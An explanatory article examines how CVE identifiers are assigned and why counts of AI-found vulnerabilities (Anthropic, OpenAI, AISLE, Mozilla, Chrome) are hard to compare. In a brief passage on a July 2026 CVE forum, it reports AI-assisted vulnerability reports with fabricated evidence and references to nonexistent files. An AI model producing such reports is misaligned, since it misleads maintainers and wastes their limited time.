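# CVE identifiers as a unit for counting vulnerabilities found by AI

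## What is a CVE identifier, and why are AI finds counted in them?

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a name for one publicly disclosed vulnerability in a software or hardware product. It has the form CVE-year-number. For instance, CVE-2025-15467 is a memory error in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet relies on to encrypt traffic. The CVE Program, a voluntary international effort, keeps the catalogue, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* give the basic principle of one record per vulnerability. That principle makes the identifiers look like a natural unit for counting, and since 2025 companies whose AI systems search code for flaws have often reported their results as numbers of CVEs.

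The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means the attacker can read secret data, alter data that should not change, or put a service out of action. The definition also covers conditions that let someone break a security policy, written or implied. A defect with no effect on security is only a bug, and CNAs should not treat it as a vulnerability. CVE identifiers exist so that a supplier's advisory, a scanning tool and a newspaper can refer unambiguously to the same flaw.

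### Who issues the names

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers, each within a stated scope. Many CNAs are software makers that cover their own products. Others are open-source foundations, national incident-response teams, firms that run bug bounties, and security researchers. Bodies called Roots oversee groups of CNAs, and the CVE Board approves the rules for all of them. MITRE, an American research organisation, is the secretariat, a top-level Root and a CNA of last resort, which assigns identifiers for products that no other CNA covers.

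The CNA with the closest scope, usually the maker of the product, gets the first chance to assign a CVE identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a Root must judge whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another CNA to assign the identifier. If the supplier is not a CNA, MITRE prefers that the supplier request the identifier, but accepts a request from the discoverer when the supplier is unwilling or cannot be reached and the claim is unique and valid.

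CVE rules recommend, but do not require, that a CNA assign an identifier when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, someone has disclosed the flaw or is expected to, and the product is within the CNA's scope. CNAs also judge whether flaws count as one vulnerability or several, so they have considerable discretion in applying the principle of one record per vulnerability.

### Reserved, published, rejected

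A CNA first reserves an identifier for a flaw whose details are still private, often while the maker prepares a fix. The CNA then publishes the CVE record, which must contain a description, at least one affected product, the type or cause of the flaw (or a note that it is not yet known) and at least one public reference other than the record itself. Once the CNA has made the identifier public, it has 72 hours to publish the record. Advisories sometimes use an identifier before its record is published, and NVD's *CVE FAQs* say the CVE Program calls such an identifier "Reserved but Public".

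The third state is rejection. CNAs must reject identifiers that they never use, and they may reject published ones, for example because two records describe the same flaw or because no vulnerability existed. A rejected identifier stays on the list to warn people not to use it. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects*, an audit by a security firm, found 1,648 rejected identifiers labelled 2025. CNAs had rejected 1,545 of them before publication. Another 85 were rejected after publication, out of some 40,000 records for the year, and 18 more after a dispute. The count of published records is therefore fairly stable, but the highest number issued in a year is a poor substitute for it because the sequence has gaps. The low rate of withdrawal is weaker evidence that the records are correct, since it would also be low if few people challenged doubtful ones.

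The year in a CVE identifier can also be misleading, because a CNA may base it on when the flaw was first disclosed, when the record was published or when the number was reserved. OpenSSL announced twelve flaws on 27 January 2026, ten with 2025 identifiers and two with 2026 identifiers.

### The list, the database and GitHub's advisories

The CVE List contains CVE identifiers and their records. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is a separate database that the US standards institute NIST launched in 2005. The list feeds the NVD, according to the CVE Program's *CVE and NVD Relationship*. The NVD imports new, changed and rejected CVE records every hour and has no part in deciding whether a record is legitimate.

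The NVD adds data to some CVE records, a process called enrichment. This data can include a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score, which rates severity from 0 to 10, and a CPE, a standard code for a product and version that lets software match a record to what a company has installed. NVD's *Vulnerability Status* also covers records that nobody has scheduled for enrichment, a group that matters for the backlog of recent years. A CVE record can be published without a score. Even when a record has one, organizations can disagree about how severe the flaw is. OpenSSL rated CVE-2025-15467 "high" on its own scale, while NIST gave it a CVSS score of 9.8, which is "critical".

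GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, issues its own advisories with their own identifiers (GHSAs). A flaw may have a GHSA, a CVE identifier, both or neither. Anthropic's public dashboard of the flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software lists both kinds under one heading, "CVEs and GHSAs assigned" (Anthropic, 2026), so the total under that heading is not directly comparable with another company's CVE total.

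### From a model's output to a credited record

An AI system produces candidates, which are suspected flaws that nobody has yet checked, rather than CVE identifiers. Anthropic counts every distinct crash or hypothesized flaw that Claude generates, before any review, as a candidate. Nobody outside the developer helps determine this number, which depends on how much code the developer gives the model and how readily the model reports suspected flaws.

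The finding is then validated, usually by the finder's side. Anthropic works with outside security firms that review Claude's findings. OpenAI's Codex Security, an AI agent that looks for flaws in code, tries to test them in an isolated environment where possible. Validation should remove false alarms, but many seem to get through, judging by the notes that the CVE Program (2026) published of its online forum on AI and vulnerability discovery, held on 30 July 2026. Speakers described reports with fabricated evidence and references to files and functions that the project did not contain. A finding can also pass validation without warranting a CVE identifier. For example, Anthropic's "true positive rate" includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer will not fix.

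The finder then decides what to report and to whom. Some genuine findings reach only the code's owner, because CNAs should not assign identifiers for products that were never publicly available. Findings can far outnumber identifiers. For example, OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* (2026) lists 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings from 30 days of scanning test users' code, and fourteen CVE identifiers from the company's open-source work. The two figures cover different code and different periods, so their ratio is not a success rate, but they would give readers very different ideas of the system if seen separately. Duplicates also surface at this stage. Anthropic lowered its total of reported findings in its update of 2 November 2026, partly because many turned out to duplicate its other findings.

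Once the report arrives, the maintainer, the person or team in charge of the project, has to acknowledge it. Maintainers may not answer for weeks, may already know of the flaw, or may judge it an ordinary bug. Even where the maintainer welcomes the reports, there can be far more bugs fixed than CVE identifiers, as with curl, a tool and library for moving data over the internet. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that AI tools, chiefly those of AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had led to between two and three hundred bugfixes in eight to ten months. Of the confirmed vulnerabilities among them, "probably a dozen or more" had become CVE records, or roughly one for every twenty fixes. The low ratio does not mean that the tools did badly, since a project can want a bug fixed even if it doesn't affect security.

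The maintainer also decides on the fix. CNAs should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, but some wait for one. The team that assigns identifiers for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, does so automatically only after a fix has reached a stable version, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*. A finder who wants an identifier sooner must ask.

The CNA assigns CVE identifiers, and the count can miss whole projects where none are assigned. *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* (Fort, 2026) reports that AISLE, the security company Fort co-founded, had finds with over 100 CVE identifiers in more than 30 projects, all from the second half of 2025 and the first days of 2026. It also reports "several hundred" similar discoveries in projects that don't assign identifiers. By the company's own tally, then, most of its finds have no CVE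 identifier that an outsider could look up.

The CNA also controls publication of the record, although the timing often depends on what the finder and maintainer have agreed about disclosure. A CNA must tell the reporter which identifier it has assigned, so a company can include it in a total before the record is public. Anthropic counts identifiers when a CNA or GitHub assigns them but lists them only after the disclosure period has ended and the record is public.

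Finally, crediting the finder is optional. The description in a CVE record must not credit any person, organisation or tool. A CNA may fill in a separate credits field, thank the finder in its own advisory, or do neither. More than one finder can also claim the same flaw. AISLE claims the original discovery of all twelve flaws in OpenSSL's January 2026 release, including CVE-2025-15467. OpenAI lists the same identifier among Codex Security's fourteen discoveries, and acknowledges that two of the fourteen had a second reporter. Both companies may well have found the flaw independently, but adding their totals together counts it twice.

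### Why people count them anyway

Despite these losses, CVE identifiers have advantages over a company's own tally of findings. They are public, so a sceptic can look up each flaw and the product it affected. They are also usually issued by someone other than the finder. AISLE's *CVE Hub*, a web page that listed 205 discoveries in May 2026, names the assigner of each identifier, such as Red Hat, GitHub or Oracle.

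Fort argues that no artificial benchmark captures how hard it is to earn an identifier from a project like OpenSSL, whose maintainers have little time and every reason to turn down a finding that is not clear-cut. This is a good argument about OpenSSL, but it is weaker where whoever assigns the identifier is less strict, and it no longer holds for all of AISLE's own findings. AISLE is now a CNA, and in August 2026 it announced a wider scope that covers flaws it discovers in other people's software where no other CNA's scope applies (AISLE, 2026). For those flaws, AISLE can assign the identifiers itself. It must still follow the CVE Program's rules, and anyone can dispute the result, but the outside check now comes after the assignment.

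AI developers have cited CVE totals since their first announcements. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* (2025) presented the system that later became Codex Security and reported that ten of the vulnerabilities it had found in open-source projects had received CVE identifiers. In June 2026, AISLE (2026) ranked organisations by their share of the 18 identifiers in a single curl release. It credited itself with six, the next AI company with three, and researchers who used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with one each.

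By September, CVE counts had appeared in a headline comparing AI systems. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reported six new identifiers within days of a post in which Stenberg said that Anthropic's Mythos model could find no more flaws in curl and that Codex Security listed none. The six flaws are evidence that AISLE's system found something the other two had missed. The "zero" covers only what those two still found on one day in August, after the curl project had fixed the flaws they had already reported. Codex Security had been among the main tools behind curl's earlier bugfixes, and Mythos had found a vulnerability in curl in May. Fort himself had written earlier in the year that the number that matters is how many findings made software more secure.

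### A naming system

At the 30 July forum, Jerry Gamblin of the security firm Empirical Security argued against reading much into the size of the catalogue. He said the CVE Program exists to solve a naming problem, and more names may only mean that more organisations have joined and now document flaws that once went unrecorded. He wanted people to measure exploitation and repair instead. His colleague Ben Edwards added that AI may speed up discovery without a matching rise in CVE records, because people still have to review and coordinate each finding. Ray Carney of Tenable, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, said a record establishes that a vulnerability exists but not whether defenders should deal with it first.

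Gamblin and Carney's argument is about risk to software users. It does not show that a count of CVE identifiers is useless for judging the finder, but anyone who uses the count that way has to justify doing so. Suppose two AI systems each find 100 real flaws. One works on the Linux kernel, whose team assigns an identifier to any bugfix it considers a possible security matter, and the other works on small projects that assign none. The first system could finish with close to 100 identifiers and the second with none, though they did equally well. For the count to measure ability, similar flaws would at least need a similar chance of receiving an identifier wherever a system finds them, and each identifier would have to be credited once, to the right finder.

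## Who decides whether a flaw gets one identifier, several or none?

The CNA usually decides how many identifiers a flaw gets. The CVE Program's rules settle some cases but leave most of the difficult ones to the CNA's judgment. The rules use "must" for a duty, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a choice. Most of the rules that affect the number of identifiers are recommendations, as this outline of the current version shows.

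| Question | Mandatory | Recommended | Left to the CNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a vulnerability? | Malware, a dependency update or the end of a product's support must not count by itself | Count default settings that let an attacker straight in; do not count defects without a security impact | Whether a product that someone has altered to be malicious counts |
| One identifier or several? | One for flaws that fully depend on each other | Separate identifiers for flaws that a developer can fix independently; one if the CNA is unsure | A new identifier or the old one for what an incomplete fix leaves open |
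| Several affected products? | One identifier if they share the vulnerable code | Separate identifiers if they do not share it, or if the CNA is unsure | – |
| Changes after publication? | Reject identifiers that a merger makes redundant, and explain why | Correct materially wrong information | Merge, split or reject published identifiers |

### What counts as a vulnerability

If a supplier concludes that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but no such rule applies when the supplier concludes that there is no vulnerability.

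Whether a flaw gets an identifier often depends on what the product is supposed to withstand. CNAs should generally not count physical attacks. Stealing a computer, for example, does not exploit a vulnerability. But if a device is meant to delete its user's data after several wrong passwords, and an attacker can bypass this protection, the CNA should count the flaw. CNAs should also not count the ability to overwhelm a server with traffic, although they may treat the lack of a common defence against such floods as a vulnerability.

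Deciding whether a default setting counts as a vulnerability is harder. CNAs should count one that is poorly documented and leads to surprising behaviour, but may decline to count one that is well documented and widely known. The CVE Program warns that these decisions may lead to more disputes than others, and it expanded its guidance on them in August.

Many AI-assisted reports seem to fail at this stage. Participants in the CVE Program's July forum described seeing more ordinary bugs presented as vulnerabilities and more reports that did not demonstrate any effect on security. They also saw findings that ignored a product's threat model, which is its makers' account of the attacks it should resist.

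If a CNA still can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier, so people have a name for the issue while they discuss it. This makes sense for a naming system, but it means an identifier doesn't prove the CNA was convinced.

### One flaw or two

The main test for separate identifiers is whether the flaws are "independently fixable", meaning a developer could fix one and leave the other. In the CVE Program's example, a program writes past the end of a block of memory (a buffer overflow) only when a number has first grown too large for the space reserved for it. These two errors should count as one vulnerability.

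Suppose an AI system finds the same missing length check in ten functions. The CNA should assign ten identifiers if each function needs its own repair, but only one if all ten call the same faulty helper function and correcting it removes the problem everywhere. Real cases can fall in between, and the program leaves the CNA to judge what counts as "independently fixable". If the CNA is unsure whether there is more than one vulnerability, it should assign a single identifier. The rules also favour assigning an identifier when it's unclear whether a vulnerability exists at all.

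CNAs should assign identifiers to vulnerabilities rather than to fixes, so one commit may correspond to several identifiers, and several commits may correspond to one. If a fix is incomplete, the CNA may assign a new identifier to the remaining weakness or keep using the old one. Two CNAs could therefore handle the same incomplete fix differently without either breaking the rules.

### The same code in many products

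Products that contain the same vulnerable code must share one identifier. When a supplier that is a CNA traces a flaw to a library it uses, it must notify the library's maker and let the maker assign the identifier first, if the maker is also a CNA. If the maker is not a CNA, the rules only recommend notifying it. In both cases, the supplier must not assign a new identifier to its own update of the library. An old, unsupported version of a product also does not get a separate identifier for a flaw that affects the supported version.

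A different rule covers products that use their own code to implement the same specification, such as a network protocol. If the specification can be implemented securely, each implementation known to be vulnerable must get its own identifier. If it can't, they must all share one identifier.

How identifiers are assigned greatly affects how much credit an AI system gets. A flaw in a library that fifty products contain adds one identifier to the system's total, while similar mistakes that fifty teams each made in their own code may add fifty. The library flaw could easily affect more people, and could have been much harder to find.

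### Refusals, disputes and rejections

The CNA with the closest scope has what the program calls a right of first refusal. *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of the program's podcast We Speak CVE, presented this right as a fundamental new concept in the 2024 rules. If the flaw is already public, a refusal sends the matter to a Root, as described above. If the flaw is still private, the next step depends on why the CNA refused. If the CNA believes there is no vulnerability, the requester has to use the dispute procedure. If the CNA accepts that the vulnerability exists but does not want to assign an identifier, no dispute is necessary, and a requester that is itself a CNA with a suitable scope may assign the identifier or ask a CNA of last resort to do so.

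A CNA must not refuse an identifier solely because the product is, for example, a cloud service or an AI system. It should also assign identifiers for products that no longer receive fixes, with a tag that marks them as unsupported. Since August, a CNA must offer a way to request an identifier without terms that would restrict the assignment or publication of the record. A CNA that doesn't loses its right to decide first whether to assign one. This prevents a company from suppressing a report by making the finder agree to secrecy before it will discuss an identifier.

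Other refusals are mandatory. CNAs must not assign identifiers to flaws planted on purpose in training software, flaws outside their own scope, or vulnerabilities that nobody intends to make public.

Anyone may dispute a decision about whether a flaw is a vulnerability, the assignment of an identifier, or the contents of a record. The parties should try to settle the dispute themselves before starting the formal procedure. A record can stay published with a "disputed" tag and an explanation, so a simple count of published records includes contested ones. Records are rarely removed outright after a dispute, as runZero's audit showed.

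A CNA can also merge two identifiers or split one after publication, so a company's total can fall or rise even when the known flaws stay the same. When merging, the CNA should consider which identifier came first and which is more widely used before it rejects the other. The program does not apply new rules retroactively, so a tally from late 2025 to late 2026 includes identifiers assigned under two versions of the rules.

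### Four findings with two identifiers each

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's (2026) public list contained 95 CVE identifiers for 91 findings. Four findings had two identifiers each, and no two findings shared an identifier. The earlier version of the CVE Program's rules, which took effect in May 2025, applied to at least some of the four pairs, but the program lists no change since then to the test for separate identifiers.

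Anthropic's *ANT-2026-5DFBSQR9 · freebsd/freebsd-src* describes a pair of bugs that Claude found in FreeBSD, a free operating system. One is in how the system disconnects a program from its terminal, and it leaves behind a pointer to memory that the system has already freed. The other is in how the system updates the protection settings of very large blocks of memory, and it makes the system treat a user's data as its own records. An attacker could combine the two to gain full control of the computer.

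The finder sent FreeBSD a single email about both bugs, which explains why Anthropic counts one finding. But the bugs are in different files, developers introduced them nine months apart in 2019, and one of the two demonstrations attached to the email needed only the terminal bug. *pkru* (markj, 2026) fixed the memory bug in its own commit, on top of the commit that fixed the terminal bug. FreeBSD then issued two advisories on the same day, *FreeBSD-SA-26:10.tty* and *FreeBSD-SA-26:11.amd64* (FreeBSD Project, 2026).

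FreeBSD is a CNA for its own system and published both records. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5398* (2026) covers the terminal bug, and its *CVE-2026-6386* (2026) covers the memory bug. FreeBSD seems to have applied the rules correctly, since a developer could fix either bug without fixing the other. In this case, counting identifiers describes Claude's work better than counting findings.

The pair for wolfSSL, an encryption library, also appears to be two bugs, but it is less clear that Claude found both. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-JS5D1Z2X · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes a function that copies a value from an incoming message into a 32-byte space without checking that it fits. This description matches the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5295* (2026), which covers wolfSSL versions before 5.9.1.

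The other identifier, CVE-2026-6678, belongs to a flaw in version 5.9.1, the release that fixed the first problem. Talos' *WolfSSL wolfSSL PKCS#7 OtherRecipientInfo integer underflow vulnerability* (2026), a report by Cisco's security research group, describes a calculation in the same feature that can drop below zero and lead to a memory overflow. The fix may have introduced this flaw or failed to remove an older one. The title of Anthropic's finding mentions only the copying error, so crediting Claude with both identifiers would require knowing who reported the underflow.

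CVE-2026-40033 and CVE-2026-44421 are duplicate identifiers for one flaw in FreeRDP, a program for controlling one computer from another. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RXYVE4DZ · freerdp/freerdp* describes a single mistake. When the program draws a stored image, it checks a rectangle that it has cut down to a maximum size, but then copies the image at its original size, so the data can overrun the available memory. Both CVE records describe this mistake in the same function and give 3.26.0 as the version that fixed it. In OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, *CVE-2026-40033* (2026) and *CVE-2026-44421* each list the other as an alias.

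Two CNAs had assigned identifiers to the same flaw. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-40033* (2026), a security firm's copy of the record, VulnCheck reserved that identifier on 8 April and published it on 26 May. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-44421* (2026) shows that GitHub reserved the second identifier on 6 May and published it on 29 May. GitHub could not have found VulnCheck's reservation on the public list in early May, because the details were still private. It could have noticed VulnCheck's record once it was published, three days before GitHub published its own.

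CNAs are advised, but not required, to ask whether a requester has already gone to another CNA and to take reasonable steps to detect duplicates. Both identifiers were still on Anthropic's list in November. The finding also has three GitHub advisories, so this one mistake has five identifiers in total.

The fourth pair concerns open62541, a library that industrial machines use to communicate. Anthropic lists CVE-2026-63559 and CVE-2026-65423 under one finding, ANT-2026-PJV7Z0AR, described as a calculation that can overflow and cause the program to write to the wrong place in memory. The list gives one description per finding, not per identifier, so the shared description isn't evidence of a duplicate. FreeBSD's two quite different bugs also share a description. The open62541 pair could be two identifiers for one flaw or one for each of two flaws.

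So the eight identifiers, which Anthropic counts as four findings, correspond to six or seven flaws, depending on how open62541 is counted. If someone else found the wolfSSL underflow, Claude found five or six of them. Neither identifiers nor findings give the correct number of flaws. Still, the extra identifiers raise the total on the public list only from 91 to 95, too little to change an impression of how good the system is.

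### Makers, hosts and cataloguers

CNAs also differ in what they gain from assigning an identifier. The clearest example is a supplier that assigns identifiers to flaws in its own products. It knows the code better than anyone, and its customers need a name for the flaw they have to patch. But the supplier is judging its own products, and each identifier can create work for its customers and embarrass the company. Suppliers also differ in how they handle flaws found by their own staff or tools, which greatly affects some counts of vulnerabilities found by AI.

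GitHub assigns identifiers for flaws in open-source projects when the maintainers ask for them. It usually has no reputation at stake in the project, and it lets small teams get identifiers without becoming CNAs themselves. Whether a flaw gets an identifier then depends heavily on the maintainer. One maintainer may request an identifier for every memory error, while another fixes the same kind of error without requesting one. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to create an advisory for what Claude finds, so their habits directly affect its totals.

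Other CNAs mainly catalogue flaws in software that they did not write. Patchstack and Wordfence concentrate on WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, and on its thousands of plugins, many of which come from small developers with no security team. VulDB and VulnCheck sell vulnerability data more generally. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* puts Patchstack, Wordfence, VulnCheck and GitHub among the 16 largest CNAs and reports a recent jump in the number of identifiers they issue.

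A cataloguing firm benefits when its catalogue is fuller and more up to date than its rivals'. It also has less access to the developers who could explain why a suspected flaw is harmless. A CNA that is not the supplier should try in good faith to notify the supplier, but doesn't have to. According to VulDB's *CVE Numbering Authority*, submitters should use an identifier as soon as VulDB has reserved it.

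This evidence does not show that cataloguers assign identifiers too freely. They may be recording genuine flaws that nobody else would have numbered, especially in abandoned plugins. Testing this would require submitting a set of similar flaws to several CNAs and comparing their decisions. Until then, a hundred identifiers from a vendor with a strict policy should not count as the same achievement as a hundred from a firm that sells a catalogue, but it isn't known which is the greater achievement or by how much.

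Some security researchers are also CNAs. The CVE Program recommends that they limit their scope to flaws they research or coordinate, and leave out products that another CNA covers more specifically. AISLE's wider scope follows this pattern. The limit prevents a finder from simply overruling a CNA that refuses to assign an identifier for a flaw in its own product.

### What assigners told the July forum

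Because AI-assisted reports are increasing, CNAs have to make these decisions faster and with less information. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, 44% of the participants polled said they worked on assigning identifiers or publishing records, and 49% said they worked on receiving and validating reports. Some described at least ten times as many reports as before, and others mentioned suppliers releasing hundreds of issues at once.

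Participants repeatedly raised the problem of duplicates. Several finders now use similar tools on the same code, so they report the same flaws. Ken Williams of Broadcom, a chip and software company, added that organisations may find a flaw internally and then receive a report of it from an outside researcher months later. Someone has to recognise that the two reports describe the same flaw before it is assigned a second identifier. Participants said that identifying duplicates and checking whether a finding qualifies for an identifier were part of their biggest burden.

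Participants also complained about unclear scope and mentioned conflicts between suppliers and CNAs over who should handle a flaw. Daniel Larson of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, described how such cases reach a CNA of last resort. AI tools find flaws in dependencies, the outside components that a program relies on, and in projects whose developers have left, and often there is no obvious CNA for these flaws. The CNA of last resort then has to decide with incomplete technical information, and it relies on advice from suppliers that may be too overloaded to answer in time. If the responsible owner turns up later, the CNAs may have to transfer the record.

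Larson's account shows why flaws in abandoned projects are hard to count. The rules recommend an identifier even when nobody will ever fix the flaw, but an AI system that looks for flaws in these projects depends on the CNAs under the most strain. Participants reported that identifiers were arriving late, so some flaws an AI system found in the spring may not be added to its total until autumn.

The forum shows what kinds of trouble CNAs face more reliably than it shows how common each kind is. More than 700 people had registered, many presumably because AI reports were already causing them problems, and the organisers treated the poll as a trial run for a broader survey. A minority reported no meaningful change, and there was no clear agreement on how far the CVE Program should change in response.

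### Discretion or uniform rules

Discretion has considerable advantages. FreeBSD's developers could tell that a single attack relied on two separate mistakes, while an outsider who saw only the demonstration might have assigned one identifier. Maintainers also know whether an attacker can reach the faulty code. The CVE Program lets Roots give their CNAs additional guidance, partly because industries, legal systems and cultures define vulnerabilities differently. A rule that suits a maker of medical devices may not suit the Linux kernel team, whose code runs on everything from phones to supercomputers.

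At the forum, Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, said that CVE procedures designed for organisations with dedicated security teams can be difficult for volunteers. If stricter rules slowed every decision, some volunteers would probably fix flaws quietly and never ask for an identifier. The counts would then become less complete, even if the remaining identifiers were more consistent.

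The case for uniform rules is that people outside the project also depend on the answer. A company that uses identifiers to prioritize patches may overlook a flaw because the responsible CNA declined to assign it one. A supplier deciding whether flaws in its own product get identifiers has a conflict of interest, and a recommendation leaves it plenty of room to justify a convenient answer. A requirement would be easier to enforce in a dispute. Uniform rules would also make AI systems easier to compare, because similar flaws would be more likely to add the same number of identifiers to each system's total.

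But changing "should" to "must" would achieve less than it seems to, because the CNA would still have to work out whether two flaws were independently fixable. That takes knowledge of the code, and two competent people could disagree. The change also would not have prevented the FreeRDP duplicate. VulnCheck and GitHub each gave the flaw one identifier, as the rules intend, but they did not coordinate. A shared register of reserved identifiers, with enough detail to recognise the flaw, might have prevented the duplicate. However, hundreds of CNAs could then read about unfixed flaws, and a leak from any one of them could do far more harm than a duplicate record.

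## How do software makers number the flaws they find in their own products?

Software makers have the most freedom in numbering flaws that their own staff or tools find, because no outside finder is waiting for an identifier. A maker can give every flaw its own identifier, group a hundred flaws under one identifier, or fix them without publishing any identifiers. In late July 2026, Business Standard (2026) reported record totals from Oracle and Microsoft and a steep rise for Google's Chrome browser, and attributed the growth in discovered flaws to more capable AI. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had announced in April that it had found 271 bugs with the help of a single Anthropic model. Mozilla counted bugs, Google counted fixes, Oracle counted patches and Microsoft counted CVE identifiers, so ranking the four totals by size would mean little.

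### Mozilla's 271 bugs

Firefox 150, which Mozilla announced on 21 April 2026, fixed 271 security bugs that Mozilla had found with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had shared with selected partners instead of releasing publicly. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the process. The team built a program around the model that let it write and run its own tests. Many copies worked in parallel, each on one file. In essence, Mozilla told each copy that its part of the code contained a bug and asked it to find the bug and build a test that triggered it. Mozilla then removed duplicates, and its engineers assessed and fixed the rest. The 271 are therefore repaired bugs, a much stricter unit than the candidates that some AI developers count.

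Mozilla's (2026) advisory for the release lists 43 CVE identifiers. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* counted 41, so Mozilla probably added two later. Both likely additions are credited to Mozilla's fuzzing team, which feeds the browser huge amounts of unusual input to see what makes it fail. Of the original 41 identifiers, 38 describe one flaw each. The other three are titled "Memory safety bugs" and cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs, 316 in total. The 41 identifiers therefore cover 354 bugs, an average of 8.6 each, but the three grouped entries average 105.

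Mozilla calls these entries "rollups" and uses them for bugs that its own people report. Of the 316 bugs, 271 came from Mythos and the other 45 from fuzzing, manual inspection and other AI models. The Mythos bugs share all three identifiers with the others, at an average of about 90 Mythos bugs per identifier.

The advisory also credits three identifiers to Anthropic staff using Claude, but these are for different bugs. Anthropic's researchers had reported them to Mozilla a couple of months earlier. Mozilla gave each its own identifier, as it normally does for outside reports, so these three bugs added as many identifiers as the 271 found internally.

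The small number of identifiers credited to Claude is a result of how Mozilla groups bugs and has little to do with how serious the bugs are. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* noted that there were only three and inferred that many of the 271 vulnerabilities were probably minor or did not merit a public identifier, but Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug.

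Mozilla rates a bug "high" based on the kind of crash it causes, and usually doesn't build an attack to test whether the bug can be exploited. Most attackers would also need to combine several bugs to get through Firefox's layers of protection. The 271 bugs are good evidence that the model can find real flaws in heavily tested code, but weaker evidence that it found 180 ways to attack a user.

The three rollups cover different sets of versions. One is for bugs in the current versions of Firefox and Thunderbird, Mozilla's email program. Another is for bugs that are also in an older version that Mozilla still supports for organisations, and the third is for bugs that go back to a still older one. The number of rollups seems to depend on how many old versions Mozilla maintains, so there would probably still have been three if Mythos had found 600 bugs.

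Grouping so many bugs under one identifier seems to depart from the CVE Program's recommendation to give independently fixable flaws separate identifiers, but it does not break a requirement. Mozilla also publishes the number of bugs in each rollup, so outsiders can work out the total.

Mozilla gives an unusually full account of what AI contributed. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Apart from the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found the other 111 itself. Of those 111, about a third came from Mythos but were fixed in other releases, a third came from other models in the same system, and a third came from older techniques such as fuzzing. Mozilla's AI system therefore found about 345 of the 423 bugs, or 82%, not counting any that outsiders found using AI.

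### Chrome's 433 fixes

The total of 433 flaws is for Chrome 150. Google announced that version on 30 June, according to the copy of its notes in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN720* (2026), a bulletin from the security team of France's research network, though press reports place the total in July. Google gives each flaw its own entry and identifier, and names itself as the reporter of most. Business Standard attributed 401 to Google, which leaves 32 reported by outsiders.

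The total was still changing after the release. Digital Citizen's *Chrome 150 Fixes 382 Security Flaws Including 15 Critical Vulnerabilities* gave a figure 51 lower than the longer list. A separate run of identifiers in that list, from CVE-2026-14381 to CVE-2026-14431, contains exactly 51 and would account for the difference. Most of them concern components that other software also uses, such as graphics libraries and the engine that runs JavaScript. Google may have held these identifiers back until other projects had time to fix the flaws, since it restricts bug details in such cases.

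For comparison, Chrome 138 had 11 security fixes a year earlier, in June 2025. Outside researchers had reported three of them, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome 138, Firefox 140 Patch Multiple Vulnerabilities*. At that time, Google did not normally publish CVE identifiers for flaws the Chrome team found itself. Chromium's *Security Release Management*, a guide for the team behind Chrome's open-source code, explains that every externally reported issue gets an identifier. Release notes had focused on outside reports since Chrome 27, partly to save time and partly to conserve "the precious resource of CVEs".

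The June notes from Google (2025) follow this practice. They give flaws found by outsiders their own entries and use a single line for "Various fixes from internal audits, fuzzing and other initiatives". There were exceptions, such as CVE-2025-6554, which Google published for a flaw that a researcher on another Google team had reported and that attackers were already exploiting.

By spring 2026 the practice had changed. SecurityWeek's *Google's Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI* counted a handful of entries "reported by Google" in the release notes of late March and early April, then 16 on 15 April, 21 on 28 April and 100 on 5 May. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) now describes it as standard practice to disclose every security bug that reaches Chrome's main public version, whoever found it. Google is also working on drafting release notes and CVE descriptions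 automatically, which would remove much of the work that was once a reason not to number internal finds.

Chrome 138 seems to have had three identifiers for its 11 fixes, while Chrome 150 had about one per fix, so the number of identifiers rose about 144-fold. If Google had already been numbering the flaws it found internally in 2025, Chrome 138 would have had about 11 identifiers, and the rise would have been 39-fold. On these figures, the change in numbering practice accounts for a factor of nearly four, and the larger number of fixes accounts for the rest. The press comparison of 433 with 11 counts fixes in both years, so it is largely unaffected by the change in practice.

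But the 11 may be too low. In a smaller update that June, Google announced three fixes and listed two flaws found by outsiders plus the "various fixes" line. Google seems to have counted that line as one fix, however many repairs it covered. If it did the same for Chrome 138, the true increase is smaller than 39-fold and the change in practice explains more.

Google's totals for whole versions, including later updates, are a useful check. It fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. The average rose more than elevenfold, from fewer than 47 per version to 536. This assumes that Google counted internal bugs the same way throughout, which it does not specify. Outside reports in the two releases also rose about elevenfold, from three to 32, although three is a very small number to compare against. Most of the increase seems to be real, even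 if its exact size is uncertain. It also continued in late July, when Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) announced another 370 fixes in Chrome 151.

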